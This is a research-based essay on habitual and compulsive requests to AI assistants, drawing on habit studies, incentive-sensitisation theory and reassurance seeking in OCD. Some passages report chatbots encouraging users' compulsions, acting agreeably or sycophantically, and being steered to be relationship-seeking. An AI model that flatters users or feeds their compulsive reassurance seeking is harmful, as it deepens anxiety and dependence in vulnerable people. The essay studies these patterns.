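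The study was observational, since nobody assigned students to move. The pattern also appeared in only seven of the twelve combinations of activity and type of change, in one of them only marginally. But the researchers tested the obvious alternative explanations. Moving changed intentions about as much in students with weak habits as in those with strong ones. There was also little sign that students who wanted to drop a habit had chosen surroundings that would help them do it.

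When the researchers measured habit by frequency alone and ignored how stable the circumstances were, the effect held in only one case, newspaper reading with or without other people. In usage records, sixty requests made at eleven o'clock are therefore quite different evidence from sixty scattered over the day.

### Does the goal really drop out?

Laboratory experiments using the devaluation test have not reliably shown that repetition produces habits in people. If it does, longer training should make people less sensitive to the value of what they get. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found this effect in 2009, but Sanne de Wit and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 2018, as have other teams. Gardner and colleagues accept that the effect does not carry over reliably from animals to people. Laboratory training may be too short, and its surroundings too bare, to form habits, since Lally's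 volunteers typically needed two months in their own homes. This would explain the failed replications, but it would not be evidence that the effect exists.

The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argued in 2020 that habitual behaviour is still driven by goals. On this view, the people who ate stale popcorn may have wanted it as part of going to the cinema, a purpose that a stale box serves nearly as well as a fresh one. One of Neal's own results fits this reading. Given a choice of descriptions for eating popcorn, people with stronger habits were more likely to choose abstract ones, such as "part of the movie experience".

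Wendy Wood, Asaf Mazar and David Neal defended the distinction between habits and goals in a reply. As Gardner and colleagues describe their view, a habit preserves a response that once served a goal. The response usually still matches what the person wants, but the goal no longer triggers it, so the response can outlast the goal. The second popcorn study gives this view some support. Using their non-dominant hand apparently made people fussier about taste, which shouldn't have happened if they were eating to complete the outing.

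Gardner and colleagues add that many real-world studies compare people who strongly intend to do something, such as spend money, with people who only weakly intend to. These studies don't test habit against a firm intention not to do it. Of the studies that do, laboratory ones suggest that habits can persist, but observational ones often find no such effect.

So there is decent evidence that familiar settings prompt familiar behaviour, but much weaker evidence that people go on regardless of what they get. Better English is no longer the reason Ben asks at eleven. The dispute is over whether he now has no reason or has one he has never put into words, such as marking the end of the working day.

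### Deciding to ask and writing the request

Turning to an assistant can be habitual even though the user usually has to compose the request. *Introducing the Habit Theory and Application Special Interest Group* describes Phillips and Gardner's 2016 proposal that people can habitually "decide" to exercise or habitually "do" the exercise. The first is an instigation habit, in which a cue selects the action, and the second is an execution habit, in which each step prompts the next. Someone may step into the shower automatically on waking and then wash with full attention, or consciously decide to have a shower and then wash on autopilot.

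Habit may instigate behaviour less often than it helps carry it out. Workplace Insight's *Most daily behaviours are driven by habits, rather than conscious decisions* reports on a 2025 study by Amanda Rebar and colleagues, in which 105 people in Britain and Australia recorded what they were doing at moments during the day. Habit triggered about two-thirds of their activities and helped carry out nearly nine in ten. These figures rely on participants' own judgements of how automatically they were acting.

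Turning to an assistant is more likely to be automatic than wording the request. Ben finds himself with the program open, but then has to paste in an email and say what he wants. Varied wording is therefore no evidence against habit. A person might automatically open an assistant whenever a task gets difficult, without ever asking the same thing twice. Zhu and colleagues found that WildChat users kept adding new types of request at a steady rate, but those users could still have been forming a habit of turning to the chatbot.

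The wording can become automatic too if the product makes it short enough. Ben might save his prompt and paste it every night, or the assistant might offer the check at eleven so that he only has to tap "yes", which is about as simple as flipping a light switch. The offer would also remove the only step where he now has to think about what he is asking for.

### Looking for the cue

People don't always know what cues their habits. Ben says he asks because it is eleven o'clock, but the cue may be closing his inbox, which he does at about that time. To act at a set time, people have to watch the clock, whereas an event can prompt them without any effort. Lally's team chose daily events as cues for this reason.

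Monge Roffarello and De Russis (2021), in *Understanding, Discovering, and Mitigating Habitual Smartphone Use in Young Adults*, developed a way to find such cues in records. They worked with more than 130,000 sessions of phone use by people aged 16 to 33. Their method groups similar sessions, adds information about the circumstances, such as the place or what the person was doing, and then searches for association rules. An association rule has the form "if these circumstances, then this app", and the usual measure of its strength is the share of occasions on which it holds:

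$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{occasions with the cue and the behaviour}}{\text{occasions with the cue}}$$

If Ben closed his inbox at home on thirty evenings and opened the assistant each time, the rule "inbox closed at home, then assistant" has a confidence of 1. We would still need to compare this with how often he opens the assistant at other times. If he has it open all day, the rule is very weak evidence that closing his inbox prompts him to use it.

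The rules varied a lot between users, so a developer can't assume that two users share a cue. Some cues never appear in the records. Monge Roffarello and De Russis, reviewing earlier work, describe people who reach for their phones out of boredom, loneliness or social awkwardness. Even a strong rule is only a correlation. Ana may open the assistant every night after closing her inbox because she has decided to study then.

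### What to expect of Ben

If Ben's checking is habitual, we would expect his requests to follow a particular cue and to be rare without it. Of the predictions, this one has the most support from research on exercise, popcorn and phones, though applying that research to assistants is an inference. It is also the least useful for distinguishing Ben from Ana and Cara, who also ask at eleven.

Ben should also be fairly insensitive to the quality of the answers. Suppose a fault makes the assistant reply "looks good" to every email for a week. Ana notices on the first night and stops asking until it works again, but Ben carries on. That alone is weak evidence of habit, because Ben hardly reads the answers and may not know that anything is wrong, whereas the people in the cinema had tasted the popcorn. For a fair test, someone would have to tell Ben about the fault and see whether he still asked.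 Even then, the result would distinguish him better from Ana than from Cara, who might be content with a week of "looks good".

Finally, Ben's requests should drop off when his surroundings change, such as when he moves flat or starts working late at the office. Cara's should drop less, since her cue is a fear that she takes with her. But a change of surroundings can also change what a person needs. If Ben stops on holiday, he may have no work emails to check.

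If all three predictions come true, we would have good reason to call Ben's requests habitual, but not to say that he fails to endorse them. Lally's volunteers chose their habits and worked for weeks to acquire them, and those who succeeded might well have passed the same tests. Gardner and colleagues point out that people often build habits on purpose, to carry them through moments of low motivation. Someone who doesn't feel like exercising may still go to the gym because they know that being there will prompt them to start.

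Ignoring the quality of one week's answers can be sensible too. A person who backs up their files every Friday rarely needs the backup, but would be foolish to reconsider making it each week. If Ben values his check because it once caught an embarrassing mistake, he has a similar reason to keep doing it even when one week's answers are poor.

Monge Roffarello and De Russis built their method into an app that showed 20 young adults their own phone habits as it detected them. The participants judged about 40% of these habits meaningless and wanted to avoid them, but did not reject the rest. In separate interviews, 10 people were more likely to see behaviour as negative when it had a precise trigger. So a tight link between cue and request may be a slight sign that a user doesn't endorse the habit, but these findings don't justify assuming that Ben wants to stop.

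We could learn a little more from a lasting drop after a move. Wood and colleagues think the declines they saw came mainly from students whose intentions were neutral or unfavourable, since those who still wanted to exercise or read the paper tended to do so in the new place. If Ben moves, still has emails to check and never takes the routine up again, he probably didn't want it very much. But we would expect the same whether he disapproved of it or had never formed a view about it.

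## How can someone want another answer without liking it?

Ben asks the assistant out of habit, without much feeling either way. Other people feel a strong urge to ask but get little enjoyment from the answer. Finn, for example, began asking an assistant to score his poems out of ten because he enjoyed the scores. Three months later he finds the scores stale, doesn't expect to enjoy the next one and wishes he asked less. Yet he wants another score whenever he sees the app's icon, and he now asks more often than at the start.

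Incentive-sensitisation theory might explain this. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed it in 1993 to account for drug addiction. They argue that the brain makes a reward attractive through one process and pleasant through another, and that drugs can strengthen the attraction without adding to the pleasure. They call the attraction incentive salience, or "wanting" in quotation marks, to distinguish it from wanting in the everyday sense. Liking is the pleasure felt when the reward arrives.

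"Wanting" and liking are different, though they usually go together. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge recalls that he and his colleagues took them for the same thing until the late 1980s. Like most researchers then, they believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of a reward, but their own experiments on rats changed their minds.

### Measuring "wanting" and liking in animals

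A rat's facial reactions give some indication of whether it enjoys its food. Sweet tastes make rats, monkeys and human babies lick their lips, and bitter tastes make them gape. Researchers film these reactions and count them in slow-motion playback. They often put a solution straight into the animal's mouth, so that it doesn't have to want the food enough to go and get it.

Researchers measure "wanting" by what an animal does before the reward arrives. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists three signs that a cue has acquired incentive salience. The animal approaches the cue, works to make the cue appear even when nothing else follows, and works harder for the reward while the cue is present.

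Rats with severely damaged dopamine systems lose the motivation to pursue food but still enjoy its taste, which is evidence that dopamine doesn't produce the pleasure. *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) tested rats whose dopamine systems the researchers had damaged with a toxin. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, even rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant areas reacted normally to a sweet solution in their mouths, although they never ate or drank of their own accord. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste.

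Researchers studied the opposite condition in mice with a mutation that left about 70% more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. They compared 12 of these mice with 12 ordinary ones on a runway with sweet breakfast cereal at the end. During training, the mutants set off sooner and went more directly to the cereal. They paused about once per trial, while ordinary mice paused about fifteen times, though both groups ran equally fast once moving. But the mutants showed no more signs of pleasure than ordinary mice when they drank sugar solution, and fewer when it was very sweet. The ordinary mice eventually caught up on the runway, so the mutants may only have learned the task faster, a possibility the researchers left open.

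An experiment with amphetamine, which raises dopamine activity, shows the role of the cue. Rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Separately, with the lever locked, they learned that a light meant free sugar. The researchers then injected amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine signals, and unlocked the lever. Pressing now produced neither sugar nor the light, which came on at intervals whatever the rats did.

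Amphetamine had no reliable effect on how often the rats pressed the sugar lever when the light was off. When the light was on, the drug's effect was about four times as large, and pressing fell back when the light went out. Rats that had learned no connection between the light and sugar didn't respond this way. Other rats given the same doses before tasting a bittersweet solution showed no more pleasure than without the drug. So amphetamine made the rats pursue sugar harder when something reminded them of it, rather than giving them a steady craving for it.

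The dopamine pathways for "wanting" run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and nearby areas, and much of their output passes through the ventral pallidum. Liking depends more on "hotspots" within some of the same regions, where opioids and other chemicals amplify pleasure. The two systems are therefore close together, and some drugs affect both. For example, morphine in the accumbens makes rats both "want" and like food more.

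*Putting desire on a budget* reports a different reading of the animal evidence. In work by John Salamone and colleagues, changing rats' dopamine changed how much effort they would make to get their preferred food, but not which food they preferred when all of it was freely available. If dopamine mainly affects willingness to make an effort, it may explain little about Finn, since asking for another score takes him only a few seconds.

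### Why a cue can bring someone back years later

Repeated use of a drug weakens some of its effects (tolerance) and strengthens others (sensitisation). In susceptible people and animals, repeated doses with breaks between them make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues. If dopamine drives "wanting", sensitised addicts should feel a stronger pull towards the drug without finding it any more pleasant. If dopamine were pleasure, they should enjoy the drug more and be able to manage on less of it, which isn't what happens.

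Withdrawal symptoms usually fade within days or weeks, but researchers have also found sensitisation in rats and people months or years after the last dose. After detoxification, a person may therefore feel well and expect little pleasure from the drug, yet still feel a sudden strong urge when they pass a place where they used to take it. The sensitised system overreacts to cues, particularly under stress and in settings where the drug seems available, but it isn't overactive all the time. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically start to crave a cigarette only as a long flight nears landing.

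This helps explain why people who often resist an urge can still relapse. If someone has a 99% chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others, their chance of resisting 100 in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

Most people who are exposed to a drug do not become addicted. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* reports that addiction develops in 25–40% of people who try heroin and under 4% of those prescribed opioids for pain. Genes, sex, past stress and the pattern of use all affect how easily a person becomes sensitised. So even if the theory applies to Finn, many other people could ask for scores as often as he does without developing the same urge.

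### A gain on the learned value

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, express "wanting" as a formula. In its simplest form, it is

$$W = \kappa V$$

Here $V$ is the value a cue has acquired through past rewards, $W$ is the pull it exerts now, and $\kappa$ (kappa) is a gain that depends on the person's or animal's present state. If that state is unchanged since learning, $\kappa$ is 1. Hunger, a stimulant or sensitisation can raise it above 1, and fullness can lower it below 1. Each kind of reward has its own $\kappa$, which is why a hungry animal mainly "wants" food.

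Suppose the app's icon has a learned value of 10 for Finn, and going to bed has a pull of 20. At $\kappa = 1$ the icon's pull is also 10, so he goes to bed. If $\kappa$ rises to 3, the icon's pull becomes 30 and he asks for a score. The score would give him 10 units of pleasure in either case, and he would predict this if asked beforehand. Zhang and colleagues call such a want "irrational", because its pull far exceeds the value the person expects from satisfying it.

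Wanting can change without any new experience of the reward. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats learned that one tone came before sugar and another before a solution three times as salty as sea water. At first, only the sugar tone made cells in the ventral pallidum fire strongly. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium overnight, giving them an appetite for salt they had never had before. The next time the rats heard the salt tone, the cells fired at least as strongly as they did for the sugar tone, although the rats had not tasted salt again.

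Multiplying a negative value by a positive gain leaves it negative, so multiplication can't make a repellent cue attractive. For such cases the model adds the logarithm of the gain instead, as $W = V + \log \kappa$. In one simulation the salt cue starts at −1.3, so $\kappa$ must exceed about 3.7 before the cue becomes attractive.

The model also implies that the last cue before a reward should gain the most pull. In another experiment, rats learned that one cue led to a second, which led to sugar. Amphetamine and sensitisation mainly boosted the brain's response to the second cue, even though the first had already signalled that sugar was coming. By analogy, Finn might feel the strongest pull once the app is open and the cursor is blinking, when he is also least able to reconsider.

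The formula gives another reason why we can learn little about what drives requests by counting them. A pull of 30 could come from a gain of 3 and a learned value of 10, or from a gain of 1 and a learned value of 30. In the second case, Finn would be asking more because the scores had become three times as rewarding. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to measure how much he likes the scores, or what he expects from them, separately from how often he asks.

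### Three meanings of "I want"

When Finn says he wants another score, he may mean any of three things. He may feel a pull when he sees the icon. He may have a considered goal, such as finding out whether a poem is good enough to submit to a magazine. Or he may endorse being moved by his desire for scores.

Some evenings Ana is tired and would rather watch television, but she opens the assistant because she has decided to study. She has the goal of using it without feeling a pull toward it. When the unwilling addict plans how to get his drug, he is pursuing a goal he doesn't endorse.

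A study of cocaine users suggests that people may be drawn to something without consciously seeking it. The users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had chosen them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as "wanting" without awareness. But the drug may instead have reinforced pressing that button without the users feeling drawn to anything. Either way, the users' own accounts were a poor guide to what they were doing.

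Liking isn't endorsement either, as these requests show:

| Request | Likes the answer? | Endorses asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's corrections to an email she enjoyed writing | Yes | Yes |
| A dull language drill before an exam | No | Yes |
| An enjoyable rant about a colleague, regretted the next day | Yes | No |
| Finn's latest request for a score | No | No |

A developer who asks users to rate each answer may therefore learn how much they liked it, but not whether they are glad they asked, and the rant would get higher ratings than the drill.

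### How well the theory holds for people

Some of the best human evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells. Patients may become apathetic about food and other rewards, but they rate the taste of milkshakes as highly as other people do. Drugs that imitate dopamine can have the opposite effect. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* reports that up to 45% of patients on such drugs may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients also take far more L-dopa, another Parkinson's medicine, than their doctors prescribe, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do.

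But unlike Finn, these patients take drugs that act directly on dopamine. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that "wanting" normally follows the value of the reward, and that the known exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine. This seems to me the most serious objection to applying the theory to chatbots, because the experiments that most cleanly separate "wanting" from liking are the ones that interfere most with dopamine.

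Measuring the two separately in people is also hard. Someone asked "how much do you want it?" may just estimate how much they would enjoy it, and if the wanting comes in bursts, they may not feel it when asked. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* describes an indirect method: timing how quickly people choose one food over another. In lean people, eating reduced hunger but did not reduce this "implicit wanting" in the same way. People with high binge-eating scores showed more implicit wanting for sweet, fatty foods. But such studies compare different people at a single time, so they can't show whether strong "wanting" led to the overeating or resulted from it.

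A study that followed drinkers for ten years avoids part of this problem. Those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Critics had objected to the theory because addicts often still enjoy their drugs. Robinson and Berridge agree that they do, but the theory requires only that "wanting" grow more than liking. They accept some of the blame for the confusion because a figure in their 1993 paper showed pleasure declining.

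They also allow that "wanting" can be unconscious, and that an unfamiliar laboratory can suppress it. Both claims have some evidence, but they make the theory harder to refute. If a study finds no craving, or no strong reaction to a cue, a defender can say the "wanting" was unconscious or the laboratory suppressed it.

Critics also dispute which drugs the theory covers. Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that it covers opioids, though some researchers think opioid use doesn't depend on dopamine the way stimulant use does. A rival account holds that addicts mainly take drugs to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people also relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

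The theory also complicates the test for habit. Someone who carries on after outcome devaluation could be acting out of habit or responding to a strong urge triggered by a cue. How flexibly they behave may help to tell the two apart. Addicts often have to improvise to get a drug, which they couldn't do by following a fixed routine. If the assistant went down at eleven, we might expect Ben to go to bed and Finn to look for another chatbot.

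### From drugs to gambling and screens

Robinson and Berridge originally meant their theory to cover only drug use, but they now think it may also apply to other behaviour, because brain scans of compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive pornography use show unusually strong reactions to the relevant cues. They suggest that some people are so prone to sensitisation that it develops without a drug. The scans mostly compare people who already have the problem with people who don't, so they don't show whether the strong reactions or the problem came first.

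Some uses of an assistant resemble gambling because the reward is uncertain. In rats, a cue that is followed by a reward half the time can become more attractive than one that always is. Finn can't tell whether his next poem will get a five or an eight, so uncertainty might add to the pull of the assistant's icon. It would add less for Cara, because the assistant nearly always tells her that her email is fine.

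Reports of chatbot addiction sometimes use "salience" in a different sense. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) finds that salience is the most common symptom in users' accounts, but it uses the word to mean preoccupation with the chatbot and does not measure how users responded to cues.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, come closer to measuring wanting and liking separately. They altered a language model's internal workings to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They measured liking by asking after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was, and measured "wanting" mainly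 by how sad people felt each week when conversations ended.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at parting rose by about 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

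Kirk and colleagues also found that 23.0% of participants became sadder at parting while liking the model less. This is weaker evidence that wanting and liking can diverge than it looks, because 68.2% of participants became sadder and 41.1% came to like the model less, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version of the model instead of a cold one, about one more showed both changes.

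However, sadness at parting is different from an urge to begin. A student may be sad when a course ends without ever having felt an urge to attend. Participants also talked to the model on a fixed schedule, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have sought it out more often as they liked it less. No study appears to have measured cue-triggered "wanting" and liking separately in people who repeat requests to an AI assistant.

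### What the theory predicts for requests

If "wanting" explains Finn's behaviour, his requests should become more frequent while his satisfaction stays the same or falls. They should come in bursts after he sees the icon or a notification, especially when he is stressed. Even if he deletes the app and feels no urge for six months, seeing the icon on a friend's phone should bring the urge back.

A rise in requests without a rise in satisfaction is the easiest of these to observe, but it has several other explanations. Finn may be writing more poems. The assistant may have got worse, so that he needs three attempts to get a useful comment instead of one. In that case his requests should cluster after poor answers and stop after a good one. He may have become a better poet who expects more from criticism, and so rates equally good comments lower than before. Or he may find the exercise dull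 but still endorse it, like someone who does more language drills as an exam approaches.

Relief from anxiety could produce the same pattern, and is a more likely explanation for Cara. If each answer used to calm her for ten minutes and now calms her for five, she has a reason to ask twice as often, even if the cue triggers the same urge as before.

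## What is known about compulsive use of AI assistants?

Clinicians call what Cara does reassurance seeking, in which people repeatedly ask for confirmation that something they fear isn't true, to relieve their anxiety. It is especially common in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and health anxiety. In OCD, unwanted thoughts or doubts, such as whether the stove is still on, set off compulsions. People with health anxiety keep fearing that they are seriously ill. Cara may have neither condition, but research on them helps explain why an answer that relieves anxiety can lead to another request.

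### Why the relief doesn't last

A person has a doubt, asks about it, and feels relieved by the answer, but then the doubt returns. The relief makes them more likely to ask the next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, because the reward is the removal of something unpleasant. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* (Haciomeroglu, 2020) adds that reassurance keeps people from finding out that what they fear wouldn't have happened anyway. For example, someone who checks every email can credit the checking when nobody takes offence.

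Reassurance can also directly strengthen the urge to seek more. Haciomeroglu cites research in which reassurance reduced people's anxiety but increased this urge. People with OCD also reported a greater urge when they asked for reassurance and didn't get it.

Repeated checking may also weaken people's trust in their own memory. In 2003 the psychologists Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had healthy students operate a virtual gas stove and check that it was off. One group then checked the stove over and over, while another checked virtual light bulbs. When both groups returned to the stove, those who had kept checking it remembered their last check about as accurately as the others, but their memory was less vivid and detailed, and they trusted it less.

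This may apply to Cara only in part. She can scroll up and read the assistant's last answer, so she doesn't have to trust her memory of it. She might still doubt whether she pasted in the version she actually sent, or whether she described her manager fairly. The students were also checking a fact about a stove, and repeated checking may not reduce people's trust in their judgement of tone in the same way.

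The two conditions differ in what people hope to get from asking. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed ten people with each condition for about ninety minutes. In each group, eight said they sought reassurance every day and found it hard to resist. Their motives were as follows:

| Motive for seeking reassurance | OCD (of 10) | Health anxiety (of 10) |
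|---|---|---|
| To prevent or prepare for something they feared | 6 | 6 |
| To share responsibility if something went wrong | 7 | 2 |
| To feel certain | 6 | 0 |
| To feel better | 2 | 5 |

The groups are small, and everyone in them had already said they sought reassurance excessively. The interviews therefore show what the behaviour is like for people who are severely affected, but not how common it is.

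All ten people with OCD said reassurance usually made them feel better, but only half of the ten with health anxiety did. The health-anxious group asked just as often, which is hard to explain if relief is what keeps people asking. Going without reassurance may have felt even worse, since all twenty said they became more fearful when they couldn't get it. Some people may also be content with an answer until they think of a gap in it. One woman would leave her doctor's office relieved and immediately think of something else she should have asked. So a user who seems dissatisfied with an assistant's answers may still be asking compulsively.

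People with OCD and people with health anxiety may also differ in whether they endorse their requests. Halldorsson and Salkovskis point out that people with OCD generally recognise that their fears are, or may be, unfounded, while people with health anxiety consider theirs rational. Suppose Hassan asks an assistant every night whether his headache could be a tumour. The next morning, when calm, he might say that anyone with a headache like his ought to keep asking. His approval would count for less if he was mistaken about the risk, but unlike Cara, he would not say he wishes he could stop.

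People can also ask about the same fear repeatedly without seeking reassurance. Halldorsson and Salkovskis distinguish seeking reassurance from seeking support, which is asking for help to cope with distress. Someone who asks "Is this email all right?" is seeking reassurance, and someone who says "I'm worrying about an email, can you help me wind down?" is seeking support. The participants with OCD said they sought support only occasionally and not compulsively. Seven of the ten participants with health anxiety couldn't think of a time they had sought support for their anxiety, and five of those seven saw no difference between support and reassurance.

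### What a chatbot changes

Before chatbots, people sought reassurance from relatives, doctors, books and search engines. In a 2026 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Golden and Aboujaoude argue that chatbots can worsen reassurance-seeking by reinforcing avoidance, because each answer lets the user escape an uncertainty they would otherwise have to learn to tolerate. They draw on clinical observation and early research, and offer the argument as a framework rather than a trial result.

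The most obvious difference between asking a chatbot and asking a person is that the chatbot is always available and will keep answering the same question. In *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, Hepburn interviews Elias Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist who treats people with OCD. He says that if you keep asking your partner whether the stove is off, your partner will stop answering after three or four times, and you will feel embarrassed. Neither happens with a chatbot, so nothing interrupts the questions.

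In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 posts that mentioned AI on a Reddit forum for OCD and found that 31 described compulsions involving it. The posters used chatbots to get reassurance, to confess things or to make decisions for them. Some did so to spare other people. One joked that their friends must think they were getting better, when they were sending the same thoughts to ChatGPT instead.

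That post also gives a reason for caution, since people who ask a chatbot questions they used to ask friends may be seeking no more reassurance than before. The switch may even be easier on the friendships, because half the people in each of Halldorsson and Salkovskis's groups said their requests frustrated others. But the friends' frustration may also have kept the number of requests down.

Chatbots can also respond to the details of a worry. One poster found ChatGPT harder to give up than Google because Google didn't get into the specifics. Many of the people Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed said that ideal reassurance came from someone who seemed confident and had clearly thought about the question. A chatbot that repeats the details of Cara's email before calling it polite comes close to this ideal. Some people with OCD study the other person's face for signs of insincerity. They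 can't do this with a chatbot, but they can always ask it whether it is being sincere.

Answers also vary, so if Cara asks the same question twice, the second reply may be slightly less reassuring, which gives her a reason to ask a third time. An answer can introduce a worry she didn't have. One of Barkhuff's posters said AI summaries in search results had drawn them into new obsessions, about which they then sought reassurance. Chatbots seem inconsistent in how they respond to the compulsion. One poster reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering requests for reassurance, and another that it had encouraged compulsions.

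It is hard to say how much harm this does. Aboujaoude describes a patient who had to find the best possible route and price for a business trip. Planning one used to take him three or four hours, but after he discovered chatbots it took ten to twelve. This is only one patient, however. Aboujaoude also suspects that chatbots are causing anxiety in people who never had it, which his team is still investigating. On the other hand, one of Barkhuff's posters said that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral. To settle this, researchers would have to measure how much reassurance people seek from all sources before and after they start using a chatbot, and none of these works did.

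### A returning doubt and a new fact

Suppose Cara has emailed her manager to say that she can't come to Thursday's meeting and will send her figures beforehand. She pastes the email into the assistant and asks if it sounds rude. The assistant replies that it is polite and clear, and she relaxes. Ten minutes later she asks whether someone who was already annoyed with her might find "can't" abrupt. The assistant thinks this unlikely, but mentions that "won't be able to" would be slightly softer. This advice would have been useful before she sent the email, but now she knows of a softer phrase that she didn't use, and she asks whether she should write again to apologise.

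Her fear came back between these questions, but nothing else happened. The email is the same and her manager hasn't replied. Her second question differs from the first because she has imagined a touchier reader, but she has no more evidence that anyone is offended than she had at eleven. The assistant answered each question reasonably, but she still ended up with more to worry about.

Grace sends the same email and asks the same first question. At ten past eleven her manager replies, "Noted. Let's talk tomorrow." Grace pastes this in and asks again whether her email was rude. Like Cara, she has asked the same question twice in ten minutes, but her second request makes sense because the reply is new evidence about how her email came across. If her manager had written "No problem", she probably wouldn't have asked again.

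So it helps to ask whether anything has happened since the last answer that could change it. This is hard to answer because the assistant has only what the user types to go on. Grace might have heard about her manager's mood from a colleague and not mentioned it. Cara can always add a detail she left out before, and it may be relevant.

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a real patient who closely resembles Cara. "Hailey", a woman in her mid-twenties with generalised anxiety disorder and depression, began using ChatGPT in 2024 because her boss wanted customer emails to have a consistent, professional tone. Two years later she was using it for about 90% of her professional emails. She would ask whether a draft sounded aggressive, revise it and ask "How about now?" She also uploaded conversations with a new partner and asked if he was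 losing interest.

Hailey knew that chatbots tend to be agreeable, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. Its answers then sometimes included a warning that they would be hard to read, which made them more convincing to her. But she still asked whether it was just saying that, so her attempt to get more honest answers had given her something else to seek reassurance about.

While waiting to hear from graduate schools, Hailey asked whether, based on previous years, she should have heard by now. Her case falls between Cara's and Grace's. An applicant learns something from a week without a letter, so asking once a week could be sensible, but very little changes within a morning. Hailey found that asking for such predictions made her more distressed, and she still had a hard time stopping.

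Hailey used ChatGPT more when she was uncertain. During a breakup or an application she turned to it several times a day, but at calmer times she could go for days without it. She didn't use it to choose presents or plan birthdays, because she trusted her own judgement there. We would expect this pattern if doubt was the cue. A habit tied to a place or a time of day would not have followed her worries so closely. But Armstrong says that Hailey also came to reach for ChatGPT without thinking, so doubt and habit can apparently both prompt use in the same person.

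Armstrong stresses that she used no standardised measures and can't show that ChatGPT caused any of this. Hailey had often sought reassurance from other people before she used ChatGPT. But the case shows that someone can make requests much like Cara's, find them hard to resist and wish to stop.

### How common is it?

Nobody has measured how many people use AI assistants compulsively in this sense. The available figures come from people who chose to report a problem, described themselves in a survey, or were assigned by researchers to use a chatbot.

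The best-known count of reported problems comes from *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction (UBC News, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, 2026). The researchers searched 14 Reddit forums for discussions of chatbot addiction and kept the 334 entries in which people described being addicted themselves. In 125 entries, the person was absorbed in role-play with fictional characters, and in 86, the person had become attached to a chatbot as a companion. Only 13 were mainly about endless questioning, and the researchers did not assign the remaining 110 to any type.

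Since everyone in the sample said they were addicted, it can't be used to estimate what share of users are. It also gives only a rough idea of how complaints divide among the types, because the mix depends on which forums the researchers searched. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* probably undercounts people like Cara. Its 13 questioners mostly moved from one topic to the next because answers were easy to get, while Cara keeps returning to the same fear. Someone like her might see her problem as anxiety and post in a forum for OCD, where Barkhuff found 31 such posts among 100. That 31% doesn't measure how common the problem is either, because Barkhuff searched for posts about AI and took those that the site ranked as most relevant. Barkhuff also sorted the posts alone.

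Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports sent to a support group for people harmed by chatbots. About half came from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians who read the reports found compulsive use in 24 (13.0%) and delusions in 102. The researchers warn that their figures are not estimates of prevalence. The 13% could be too low even for this group, because people wrote in their own words and may not have mentioned compulsive use if they were more concerned about a delusion or a lost job. It would be far too high as a share of all users, since people who are doing fine don't write to a support group.

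Surveys include people without a problem. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Participants defined dependence on AI in their own words and then said whether they felt dependent. Seventy-four, about 26%, agreed at least somewhat that they did. Yet even these 74 disagreed, on average, with the statements in existing questionnaires about AI dependence. For example, they typically disagreed that they felt uneasy or upset when they couldn't use a chatbot.

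Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires miss what young people mean by dependence. To these participants, it meant turning to a chatbot constantly, for almost anything, and handing over thinking they used to do themselves. Many worried that their skills were fading. This is a real concern, but it differs from compulsion, since a programmer may regret writing less code herself and still be able to stop using the assistant. A few answers sounded more like Cara's. One participant felt slightly distressed when chatbots were unavailable, and another used them to double-check things for reassurance.

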